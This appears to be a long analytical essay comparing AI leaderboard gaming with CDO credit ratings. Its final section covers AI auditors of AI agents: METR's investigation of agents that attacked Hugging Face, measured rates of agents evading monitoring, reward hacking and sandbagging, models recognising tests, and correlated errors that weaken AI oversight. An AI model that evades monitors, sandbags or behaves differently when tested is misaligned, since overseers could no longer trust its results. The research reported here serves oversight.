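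In its first replies, LMArena stressed that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison complained that these replies missed the problem. If a company can try dozens of versions and leave the other scores unpublished, he wrote, the site gives it a reason to game the ranking, and the public loses a useful signal of how well the company's work is going.

### Learning from the voters' questions

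Private testing also gives a developer data, because a company that runs its own model for the Arena receives every question that visitors put to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received less than a third. LMArena answered that open models made up 40.9 percent of the leaderboard's battles and that the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The disagreement is mostly about how to label open models, because the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6 percent.

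To see whether the data helped, the researchers trained three versions of a model, with 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples drawn from Arena battles. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from the site. For each question, an OpenAI model picked the better answer between that version's and a small Llama model's. The win rate rose from 23.5 percent to 42.7 and then 49.9 percent as the share of Arena data increased. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores fell from 66.5 percent to 64.4, then rose to 65.9.

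The experiment shows that training on one test's questions can double a model's score on that test without changing its scores on others. LMArena is right that it does not measure the Arena itself, since ArenaHard has no human voters. A steady supply of new questions offers less protection than it seems to, because visitors repeat questions. In Cohere's records, 7.3 percent of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

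The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was secret. The policy had been public since March 2024, when LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, announced that developers could test unreleased models anonymously, see the results privately and withdraw a model early. But LMArena conceded that it needed to say explicitly that a developer could test several variants at once. It also promised to list retired models, after Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles, compared with 47 on the official list.

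By April 2026 Arena had written these promises into its rules. If a model was tested before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. If the old votes still count toward the score, the new ones shrink a lucky gain but don't remove it. A 13-point lucky gain from 3,000 votes would fall to about 8 points after another 2,000. The rules still allow private testing of many variants, and they don't require anyone to publish the losing variants' scores.

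### FrontierMath

Some benchmark developers try to prevent all this by keeping their questions private. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, announced one such benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024. It consisted of hundreds of new, unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, with answers that a computer could check. At the time, models solved less than 2 percent of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent.

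The same day, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about that support. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, publicly admitted that this had been a mistake. He said that a contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors.

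Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to their solutions. The two organizations had verbally agreed that OpenAI would not train models on them. In response to the criticism, Epoch completed a held-out set of about 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 percent, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI had trained on them. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different subset of problems, and the released model differed from the December one. (Both scores are now far out of date.) The episode still undermined the purpose of a private test, because outsiders had believed that no developer had seen FrontierMath, when the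 first company to announce a striking result on it owned most of the questions.

Arrangers at least had equal access to a rating agency's software, whereas here only one competitor had the solutions. The held-out set reduced that advantage but didn't make it easier for outsiders to discover the contract or the funding.

### Who pays for the rankings in 2026

When Singh and colleagues collected their data, the Arena had no commercial product. In September 2025 it launched a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how users judge their models. Annualized revenue had reached $30 million by December and passed $100 million by June 2026, according to *$100M in eight months* by Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos. The Next Web cautioned that this revenue is less secure than subscription income, because the figure projects a recent rate of sales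 over a year and customers pay for what they use. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

*LMArena Raises $150 Million*, a January 2026 company press release, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use LMArena's evaluations to improve their models. All three also appear on its public leaderboard.

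Design Arena, which ranks models on visual design, has a similar business. *Design Arena*, a profile by the private-market research firm Sacra, estimates that the company's annualized revenue reached $60 million in July 2026, mostly from a few leading AI developers. They pay for private evaluations, data on what users prefer, and benchmark results to publish on launch day.

The companies at the top of these rankings are also the operators' best customers, a position close to that of a bond issuer paying Moody's. But an operator has less room to favor a customer than a rating committee had. Arena can't simply vote for a higher grade, because the grade comes from millions of members of the public, and it has released its ranking code and part of its data. It still decides the rules on how many private entries to allow, how often a model appears, and when to retire it.

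Those rules seemed to favor big developers before any of them was a paying customer, so fees cannot explain what Singh and colleagues found. LMArena said that large companies develop more models and that visitors like to see the best ones, and both explanations are plausible. The fees could still make the rules harder to change, because a limit on private variants would now restrict a kind of testing that the operators' largest customers want.

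### Tests that models recognize

AI models can sometimes detect from the wording or setting of a task that they are probably being tested, a weakness of AI benchmarks that has no equivalent in structured finance. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and look for it by reading the model's written reasoning or by asking the model. It matters most for tests of behavior, such as whether a model will deceive its user, because a model that behaves well when it detects signs of a test may behave differently with a customer.

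In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic wrote that the model voiced suspicions that it was being tested, and did so more often than its predecessors. These suspicions could make its test results a weaker guide to its behavior in real use.

The finding needs careful interpretation because a model can say that a task might be a test without acting differently as a result. It would also help to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it does so just as often in real conversations, it can't tell the two apart, and its good behavior in tests may carry over. If it rarely suspects a test in real use, the test results are much weaker evidence of what customers will see.

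A bond cannot do this, although the people selling it could exploit the test. Homeowners stop paying because they lose a job or because their house has fallen in value, and they don't know whether a program at S&P is simulating their default. A closer comparison is the Volkswagen diesel car, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Volkswagen engineers designed the software to do this, whereas a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it to.

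This also limits what secrecy can achieve. Hiding the questions stops a developer from training on them, but a model can still detect that an unfamiliar question looks like part of an exam.

### How far the comparison with rating models goes

Leaderboards share three of the conditions that let arrangers work backward from a target rating when they built CDOs. First, the target is visible, since any developer can read Arena's rules and many of its past votes. Second, repeated attempts take little extra work because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a developer usually finishes a project with several candidate versions and can enter them all. Third, a high rank brings press coverage and customers.

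Chatbot Arena creates different incentives from structured-finance ratings. A AAA grade was a threshold, often with legal force, so an arranger whose deal had more credit support than the grade required had a reason to remove the excess. No law gives a model special treatment for ranking first on the Arena, and a developer with a comfortable lead gains nothing by making its model worse. Because there is no passing grade to stop at, the developer keeps competing for a few more points, although differences that small at the top are often due to chance.

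That could change if buyers turned the ranking into a requirement. If a government department bought only models from Arena's top ten, the difference between tenth and eleventh place would be worth a lot of money, and the developer in eleventh place would have a strong reason to enter 27 variants.

An AI model is also less fixed than a CDO tranche. An investor who bought a AAA tranche got the same tranche that the agency had rated, even if the manager later traded some of the assets in the pool. In the Llama 4 episode, the public never got the version with the high score, which had no real parallel in the CDO market. Developers also keep updating models after release, so even a score obtained honestly can go out of date in months.

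But the same looseness makes errors easier to correct. LMArena could put the public version of Llama 4 into battles and have a new ranking within days. Investors in mortgage CDOs learned that the ratings were wrong only when homeowners defaulted, after the investors had already bought the bonds. Someone who chose the wrong chatbot because of a leaderboard can usually switch to another.

### Held-out questions, blind data and full disclosure

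In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a program that tests models on data their developers cannot see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, researchers contribute datasets and tasks, and NIST runs leading models on them. Developers can also submit models to learn how they compare with competitors on the same criteria.

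AITE starts by testing models that process both images and text, using tasks from quantum science, genomics and video analysis for public safety. NIST has warned that results on so few tasks may not predict performance elsewhere, and that publishing a result does not mean the government endorses the product. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away.

Blind data would have prevented the FrontierMath problem, provided that no developer paid for the questions or saw the answers. But blind data becomes less effective with repeated use. If a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can record the questions, so an evaluator has to run the model elsewhere or keep writing new ones. Repeated scores also reveal information, because a developer that could submit 50 versions to a secret test and see every result could pick the luckiest one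 without reading any of the questions.

Disclosure is the more direct remedy for that problem. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to testing about three variants at a time. If each variant received 1,000 votes, a limit of three would cut the expected gain from luck from 22 points to about 9. But developers could get around the limit by testing one batch after another, so it would do little unless Arena also published every score.

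Arena has a serious argument against full disclosure. Developers already try many versions before a release, and Arena's *FAQ* presents the codenamed models as a way to open that process to the public. If every failed experiment became public, companies might hire their own raters instead, and outsiders would then see fewer early models and get less data. The Next Web reports that Arena already competes for customers with firms that supply such raters.

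The loss might be smaller than it sounds. If a company used its own raters to choose a version and entered only that one, its Arena score would get no lucky boost from the selection, because different votes would be used to choose the version and to score it. Arena could get the same result, without forcing developers to reveal their failures, if it discarded all votes from before a model's release and published the number of variants the developer had tried. Neither step would stop a developer from choosing a version for stylistic features such as emojis.

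Disclosure rules would also need to cover money and access. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 evaluation reports on leading models, dating from 2023 to early 2025, some of them by the developers themselves. On a scale from 0 to 2 for how fully they described the evaluation, the reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 on what access and resources they had, and 0.15 on how they were chosen and paid. FrontierMath's early readers also lacked this kind of information about money and access.

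Keeping a test private also makes it harder for outsiders to check. Griffin and Tang needed a published AAA standard to catch an agency breaking it. Similarly, Singh and colleagues could count retired models and measure how often questions were repeated because the Arena had released battle records and code, and Cohere had kept the questions it received. With a fully blind test, outsiders can't check whether the answer key contains mistakes or whether the tasks resemble real work. They have to trust the operator, as investors had to trust the rating agencies' committees.

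A benchmark operator could publish each set of questions after replacing it, so that outsiders could check the answers and judge whether the tasks were sensible. The operator would then have to keep paying experts to write new questions, and for a test like FrontierMath those experts are professional mathematicians. The companies with the most money to spend on such questions are the AI developers whose models the test evaluates.

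## The correlation assumption in CDO ratings

Suppose a CDO holds two $1 bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The CDO sells two $1 tranches, and the senior one loses money only if both bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is 1 percent (10 percent of 10 percent). If the bonds always default together, the chance is 10 percent, and the senior tranche is as risky as either bond.

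Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, use this example to show what was new about CDOs for the rating agencies. An agency that rates one company at a time can ignore whether other companies would default along with it. To rate a CDO, it has to estimate the default correlation:

Default correlation = (chance that both default − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

Here p is each bond's chance of default. The correlation is 0 if the two defaults are independent and 1 if the bonds always default together. If p were 10 percent and the bonds defaulted together 4 percent of the time, the correlation would be one-third.

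### The one-factor Gaussian model

With 100 bonds there are far too many combinations of defaults to estimate one by one, so the agencies needed a formula. The CDO programs of Moody's, S&P and Fitch all came to use versions of the same one, called the Gaussian copula. Its simplest form treats each borrower's finances as a mixture of the economy and individual luck:

X_i = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Z_i

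- X_i is the financial condition of borrower i at the end of the year.
- M is the state of the economy, which all the borrowers share. A low value means a bad year.
- Z_i is borrower i's own luck.
- ρ (rho) is a number from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in X_i that comes from the economy, and also the correlation between any two borrowers' conditions.

M and every Z_i are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Φ(x) is the chance that such a draw falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. A borrower defaults if X_i is below Φ⁻¹(p), which happens with probability p whatever the value of ρ. For p = 5 percent, the cutoff is −1.645.

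Now suppose the economy turns out to be m. Borrower i then defaults if Z_i is below (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·m) / √(1 − ρ). In a very large pool individual luck averages out, so the share of borrowers who default is:

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·m) / √(1 − ρ))

For a year so bad that only one in 100 is worse, m is −2.33. With p = 5 percent and ρ = 0.3, the expression in the outer brackets is (−1.645 + 0.548 × 2.33) / 0.837, or −0.44. Φ(−0.44) is 0.33, so a third of the borrowers default.

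| ρ | Defaults in a middling year (m = 0) | Defaults in a 1-in-100 year (m = −2.33) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.5% | 60% |

The default rate averages 5 percent over many years in every row. When the correlation is higher, fewer defaults happen in ordinary years and more in bad ones.

### Thin tranches that fail together

If a mortgage pool has p = 5 percent and ρ = 0.3, and we assume for simplicity that a defaulted loan pays nothing, the pool loses 33 percent in the 1-in-100 year. That would wipe out a tranche that covers losses from 10 to 13 percent of the pool, but so would much milder years. The pool's losses pass 10 percent in about 15 years out of 100. Because the tranche is so thin, they also pass 13 percent, and wipe it out, in 10 of those 15.

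Suppose a CDO buys this tranche from 100 such pools and sells 76 percent of its own bonds as AAA. The AAA holders lose money once more than 24 of the 100 tranches fail completely. An analyst who correctly gives each tranche a 10 percent chance of total loss, but treats the tranches as independent, would calculate about a 1 in 76,000 chance that 25 or more fail. But all the pools depend on the same economy, so the 100 tranches fail in the same years, and the CDO loses everything, including its AAA tranche, one year in ten.

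The first round of pooling makes this worse. A divorce or an illness can make one homeowner default, but a tranche of a pool of thousands of mortgages fails only when a common cause makes enough owners default at once. The tranches are therefore much more correlated with one another than the mortgages are. If the pools were all alike and very large, their tranches would fail in the same years even with ρ at 0.05, although a ρ that low would make such years rarer. AI systems that check the same work can also fail together if they share a cause of error.

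Real mortgage pools differed by region, lender and date, so some of their tranches should have survived when others failed. But CDOs lost much of that protection because their assets were so similar. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 533 CDOs of asset-backed securities issued from 2005 to 2007. On average, about 70 percent of the assets were securities backed by home loans, and another 19 percent were tranches of other CDOs, which were also concentrated in housing. About three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 or 2006.

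### Where Moody's got its numbers

Gary Witt told the crisis commission how Moody's chose its correlations (*Statement of Gary Witt*, 2010). He joined the company's CDO group as an analyst in 2000 and was one of its managing directors from March 2004 to September 2005.

When Witt arrived, Moody's modeled the real pool as a smaller number of imaginary bonds that defaulted independently, instead of using the Gaussian model. It called that number the diversity score. In Witt's example, a CDO holds $100 million of BBB bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of default and no recovery, and its senior tranche is $70 million. If the diversity score is 10, the model has ten bonds of $10 million, and the senior tranche loses money if more than three default. The chance of that is about 0.1 percent, which corresponds to roughly an Aa2 rating. With a score of 20 for the same pool, the tranche loses money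 only if more than six bonds of $5 million default, and the chance drops to 1 in 30,000, easily enough for Aaa.

The diversity score therefore depended on an assumed correlation between defaults. However many identical bonds a pool holds, its score cannot exceed 1 divided by their default correlation. Moody's assumed a correlation of 14 percent between two mortgage bonds of the same type, so a pool of them could score no more than about 7. It assumed 3 percent between a prime mortgage bond and one backed by riskier loans, and zero between home and commercial mortgages.

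Moody's had little evidence for these figures. It explained in its September 2000 paper that very few structured securities had ever defaulted, so it relied on "a priori views" of how different types were related. Witt understood the figures to be educated guesses from conversations with analysts who covered each type. Moody's kept them almost unchanged until 2005.

Early CDOs held a mixture of assets, such as mortgages, credit card debt and aircraft leases, and typically scored 16 to 20. After 2001 several of these asset types lost a lot of money, and buyers came to prefer CDOs made mostly of mortgage bonds. The average score for CDOs of BBB-type securities fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004. Witt, who has a doctorate in statistics, thought that independent imaginary bonds were becoming a poor stand-in for such similar assets.

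In August 2004 Witt published an alternative, the correlated binomial, which put correlation directly into the model. Moody's approved it for CDOs of trust-preferred securities and for mortgage CDOs with a diversity score below ten, which were rare. In June 2005 it adopted the Gaussian copula for mortgage CDOs instead. (Benmelech and Dlugosz date this change to 2004, but Witt, who was at Moody's at the time, gives the 2005 date.) That September Moody's brought back the correlated binomial as a shortcut, adjusted to reproduce the copula's results.

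The June 2005 model used new correlations, which Witt believes were based on a more systematic study of data. The correlation was 27 percent between two subprime bonds issued a year apart and 4 percent between a subprime bond and a prime one. These are values of ρ, so they can't be compared directly with the old default correlations. Witt's 2004 paper converted default correlations to ρ by finding the ρ that gives the same chance of both bonds defaulting. For bonds with a 5 percent default probability, the old 14 percent converts to a ρ of about 39 percent, so the new correlation was lower, at least for subprime bonds from different years.

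The new model also dropped the assumption of independence, so it was not necessarily more lenient. In Witt's example of a CDO of BBB-type bonds, a top tranche with a 23 percent cushion below it had an expected loss of 0.0067 percent under the new model and 0.0037 percent under the old one. With a 19 percent cushion, the two figures were nearly equal.

An appendix to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff report describes the new method. If the CDO's pool was fixed, Moody's simulated its actual bonds. If a manager could still trade or had not finished buying, Moody's modeled the pool as a set of identical bonds, using only four numbers: the number of bonds and their default probability, recovery rate and correlation. The default probability came from Moody's own rating of the bonds, so if Moody's had rated the mortgage bonds too generously, its CDO model included that error as well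 as any error in the correlation.

### Why good years could not reveal the error

By 2005 Moody's had more data, but the data came from years of rising house prices. As the middle column of the table above shows, a pool with ρ = 0.6 has about a ninth as many defaults in a middling year as one with ρ = 0.05. An analyst who watched the highly correlated pool for several ordinary years would see defaults of around 0.5 percent and might well decide that the loans were ten times safer than they were. Ten years of data would probably not correct this, because there is a 90 percent chance that none of them would be a 1-in-100 year.

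Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2007) called such securities "economic catastrophe bonds" because they default only when the whole economy is in serious trouble. Until then they pay on time, and every payment looks like evidence that the rating is right. Subprime lending also had little history. Lenders made $97 billion of subprime loans in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006.

Witt says that Moody's models used fairly recent data and so implicitly assumed that house prices would not fall sharply nationwide, which had not happened since the Great Depression. Moody's had a newer mortgage model that ran each loan through 1,250 economic scenarios, but house prices in those scenarios rose by an average of about 4 percent a year, and Moody's did not begin using a version for subprime loans until late 2006. By the first quarter of 2009, prices had fallen 31 percent nationally.

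### How small errors grow in a second layer

Coval and colleagues measured how sensitive a CDO's rating is to errors in its inputs. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of default over five years, and investors recovered half its value if it defaulted. The default correlation was 0.2 within each pool and zero between pools. Each pool's middle tranche absorbed losses from 6 to 12 percent and was rated BBB−. They then built a second CDO from the 40 middle tranches and divided it into tranches at the same points. Everything above its bottom 6 percent was rated AAA.

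They then changed the default probability. At 7.5 percent instead of 5, the original bonds stayed in the BB range, but the second CDO's middle tranche fell from AAA to the BBB range. At 10 percent, the same tranche lost half its expected payoff and dropped off the rating scale. The senior tranche of an original pool lost only 0.01 percent of its expected payoff at 10 percent, though its rating fell to the A range.

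An error in correlation had a similar effect. When the correlation within each pool rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the second CDO's middle tranche lost a quarter of its expected payoff. These effects appeared even though the pools were assumed to be independent of one another, which was too optimistic for the housing market.

*CDO Ratings and Systemic Instability* (Crawford, 2010) gives an even starker example from a book by Robert Pozen. There are 100 pools of 100 mortgages each. In each pool, one thin tranche fails if at least ten mortgages default. A CDO buys that tranche from all 100 pools, and one of the CDO's own tranches fails if at least ten of the tranches it bought fail.

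| Chance that a mortgage defaults | Chance that the mortgage tranche fails | Chance that the CDO tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 0.05% |
| 6% | 7.8% | 25% |
| 7% | 16.2% | 97% |

In each row, the mortgages default independently but share a default rate, which rises in every pool at once. That rise is enough to turn an almost perfectly safe CDO tranche into one that is almost certain to fail. An agency could therefore get a CDO badly wrong by underestimating the default rate by two percentage points across all the mortgages, even if it judged the correlation between individual homeowners correctly.

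### Predicted and actual losses

According to the default table Crawford reproduces, Moody's expected 0.0029 percent of Aaa structured securities, or about 1 in 34,000, to default within five years. S&P expected 0.118 percent. But four-fifths of the Aaa mortgage-CDO tranches that Moody's rated in 2006 missed principal payments.

"High-grade" CDOs, which held mortgage bonds rated A or better, failed sooner than "mezzanine" CDOs, which held mostly BBB bonds. By the end of 2008, all of the AAA tranches of 2006 high-grade CDOs were in default or very close to it, compared with just over half of those in mezzanine CDOs. The mezzanine figure passed 90 percent by the end of March 2009. Arrangers had relied on the bonds' better ratings to give high-grade AAA tranches a much thinner cushion against losses. Those tranches could lose money after the pool had lost only about 6 percent, while a mezzanine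 CDO's AAA tranche was typically safe until losses reached 19 percent.

Among the first-mortgage subprime bonds of 2006, only 0.1 percent of the AAA tranches by value were impaired at the end of 2008, compared with 40 percent of AA, 82 percent of A and 97 percent of BBB. CDOs had bought mostly from the lower three grades.

Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found much the same pattern in the cash that investors eventually received. They assembled payment records for about 143,000 mortgage securities without government backing. On average, the AAA securities issued up to 2008 had lost 2.3 percent of their principal by the end of 2013, and the AAA subprime securities had lost only 0.42 percent. A summary of the same title from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute lists average losses of 33 percent for AA, 39 percent for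 A and 47 percent for BBB.

These results are evidence against the popular view that the AAA rating on subprime mortgage bonds was worthless. Moody's had downgraded most of the Aaa mortgage bonds from 2006, but a downgrade is a forecast, and most of those bonds went on to lose little or nothing. Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the agencies' misrating of AAA mortgage bonds was modest.

"Modest" understates these losses. Ospina and Uhlig concede that a loss of more than 2 percent might be expected of a BBB security, and that AAA securities should almost never lose anything. The average also includes many older bonds, and AAA bonds issued from 2006 to 2008 lost nearly 5 percent. The figures also apply only to investors who could wait until 2013, and many could not because they had borrowed overnight against their bonds. In mid-2007 lenders typically lent the full value of a structured security,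 but by the end of 2008 they lent only about half, and borrowers who could not make up the difference had to sell into a falling market.

Still, Ospina and Uhlig make a good case that the worst rating failure was in CDOs, the second layer of securitization. They left CDOs out of their data, but they accept that CDO losses were large and that the agencies misrated CDOs more badly than mortgage bonds. Write-downs support this. From 2000 to 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and only $736 billion of CDOs. But CDOs of asset-backed securities accounted for $218 billion, or 42 percent, of the $520 billion that financial institutions worldwide had written off by February 2009.

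### The formula, its inputs and the people who used it

Witt objected to the Gaussian copula on technical grounds before Moody's adopted it. The normal distribution has thin tails, meaning it gives extreme events very little probability. In a CDO model, this makes very safe bonds seem to fail almost independently. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and two bonds each have a 5 percent chance of default. If one defaults, the chance that the other does too rises to 14 percent. For two bonds with a 0.1 percent chance, it rises to only 1.5 percent. In reality, if a mortgage bond that safe has failed, there is probably a housing crisis and the other bond is in danger too.

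Witt worried about this mainly for high-grade CDOs, where he thought the copula might have lowered Moody's standards. The complete failure of the 2006 high-grade AAA tranches suggests that he was right, though their thin cushions would have been a problem under many models. Arturo Cifuentes, an analyst cited by Benmelech and Dlugosz, also suspected that the new method was less strict than the old one, but he based this on a rough calculation that he said was not conclusive.

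For mezzanine CDOs, the main problem was probably the correlation assumption rather than the formula. More than 80 percent of the Baa mortgage bonds from 2006 missed principal payments. With a default probability of 5 percent, roughly Witt's figure for BBB bonds, and Moody's 27 percent correlation, the chance of 80 percent or more defaulting under the Gaussian copula is about 1 in 370,000. It rises to 1 in 400 with a correlation of 60 percent and 1 in 45 with 90 percent. An agency that had expected mortgage bonds to fail together could have used the same formula to show it, and very few CDO tranches would have earned a AAA. The older model was no safer, since it was more lenient than the copula in Witt's example.

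Those who blame the formula can reasonably reply that a model with a single fixed ρ cannot represent a change in correlation. The economist Raghuram Rajan, whom Crawford quotes, warned in 2005 that correlations near zero in normal times can suddenly rise to one. A ρ estimated from normal times is useless in a crisis, and nothing in the formula shows this. But an analyst could still have run the model again with a crisis value for ρ, or asked what would happen if house prices fell by 20 percent.

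Witt thinks Moody's would have struggled to justify much higher correlations in 2005. The historical data did not support them, and investors seemed less worried every year. The extra interest investors demanded on Aaa mortgage CDOs fell from more than 0.6 percentage points in 2003 to less than 0.3 in June 2005. Witt asks why investors accepted so little if Moody's published methods were obviously poor. He is defending his former department, but the question is fair. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, likewise reject the idea that finance insiders caused the crisis by deceiving uninformed borrowers and investors. The banks that created CDOs kept many of them. Crawford cites a study that found the best predictor of a bank's losses was the amount of CDOs it had issued in 2007.

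Investors and banks made the same mistake, but that doesn't excuse the agencies, whose job was to examine the risk more closely than a buyer could. Moody's spent little on this work. Witt's group had no research staff of its own, and his boss once refused to pay an extra $20,000 to hire a quantitative analyst Witt badly wanted. Some people outside the agencies had already identified the problem. In 2003 the credit risk specialists Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai wrote that the usual models ignored how shocks to the whole economy affect every borrower at once.

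The inputs deserve most of the blame, and the most damaging was an assumption about house prices that Moody's never stated as a number in its CDO model. It made the mortgage bonds look too safe and too independent of one another. A forecast could have corrected it, though old data could not, and the company had one. In October 2006, Moody's Economy.com, a separate subsidiary, predicted that national house prices would probably fall in 2007 for the first time since the Depression.

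In March 2007 Moody's published a hypothetical test of a CDO made entirely of subprime bonds, in which a tenth of the bonds defaulted and Moody's downgraded the rest by four notches. It estimated that it would then downgrade every tranche of the CDO, and that every tranche below Aaa would become junk. Moody's began downgrading subprime bonds in bulk on July 10, and after that date it rated another $51 billion of CDOs, 88 percent of them Aaa.

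## AI systems used to check AI systems

In the summer of 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, came to attack Hugging Face. Two worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, plus 1.2 million entries from a message board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even at one million tokens each, a person reading full time would need about 30 years to read all 1,300.

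The researchers had other AI agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. It ran about 5 percent of the agents in the incident, and an unreleased OpenAI model ran nearly all the others.

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers could check only samples. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that it missed other errors. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make bad behavior look more innocent. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident it would have detected them.

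A second review by an AI agent did not necessarily help. In one case, an analysis agent did not make clear that the act it was describing was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to review the same act, it suggested that the first agent might have been too harsh.

METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But nobody could have read the material by hand in the weeks available, so the realistic alternative was to leave most of it unread.

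### Detection rates and false alarms

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well AI models do this kind of reading. They reran a test from METR (2025), which had collected transcripts of agents working on test tasks and asked human reviewers to label the misbehavior. The auditors were two models from METR's original test, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts.

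An auditor can catch more misbehavior by flagging transcripts on weaker evidence, but it will also flag more innocent ones. When 5 percent of innocent transcripts were flagged, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and about 80 percent of the sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do). Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because researchers had told a model to do badly and then edited the instruction out of its recorded reasoning. A model that hid its abilities without being told to might leave different traces.

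When misbehavior is rare, an auditor with a 5 percent false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than real ones. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2 percent of them. At that rate, a company with 100,000 such sessions would have 2,000 bad ones. An auditor that catches 95 percent of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would flag 1,900 bad sessions and 4,900 innocent ones, so 72 percent of its alarms would be false. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, apparently from Hall and Thompson's study.

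Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not good enough where an auditor must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. The estimate comes from subtracting the expected false alarms:

Share of bad sessions = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 6.8 percent of sessions, and (6.8 − 5) / (95 − 5) gives the right answer, 2 percent. But the result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were actually 6 percent and the company still assumed 5, it would estimate that about 3.1 percent of sessions were bad.

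The company could cut false alarms by acting only when two auditors flag the same session. Both would flag 245 of the 98,000 innocent sessions if their false alarms were independent, but about 2,100 if their false alarms had a correlation of 0.4. A second auditor is therefore much less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

### Models that give the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second comparison, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they picked the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random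 picks.

Random picking is too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even unrelated test-takers would overlap on them. But temptation can't easily explain why models from the same company overlapped more than others did, or why a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time.

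More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even across companies and designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Their measure starts from the agreement that two models would show by chance:

Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. If they match on 91 percent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly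 higher on harder questions, so the rise probably isn't mainly due to the difficulty of the questions strong models still get wrong.

When one model grades another model's answers, mistakes the two share distort the grades, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

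### How many opinions a panel contains

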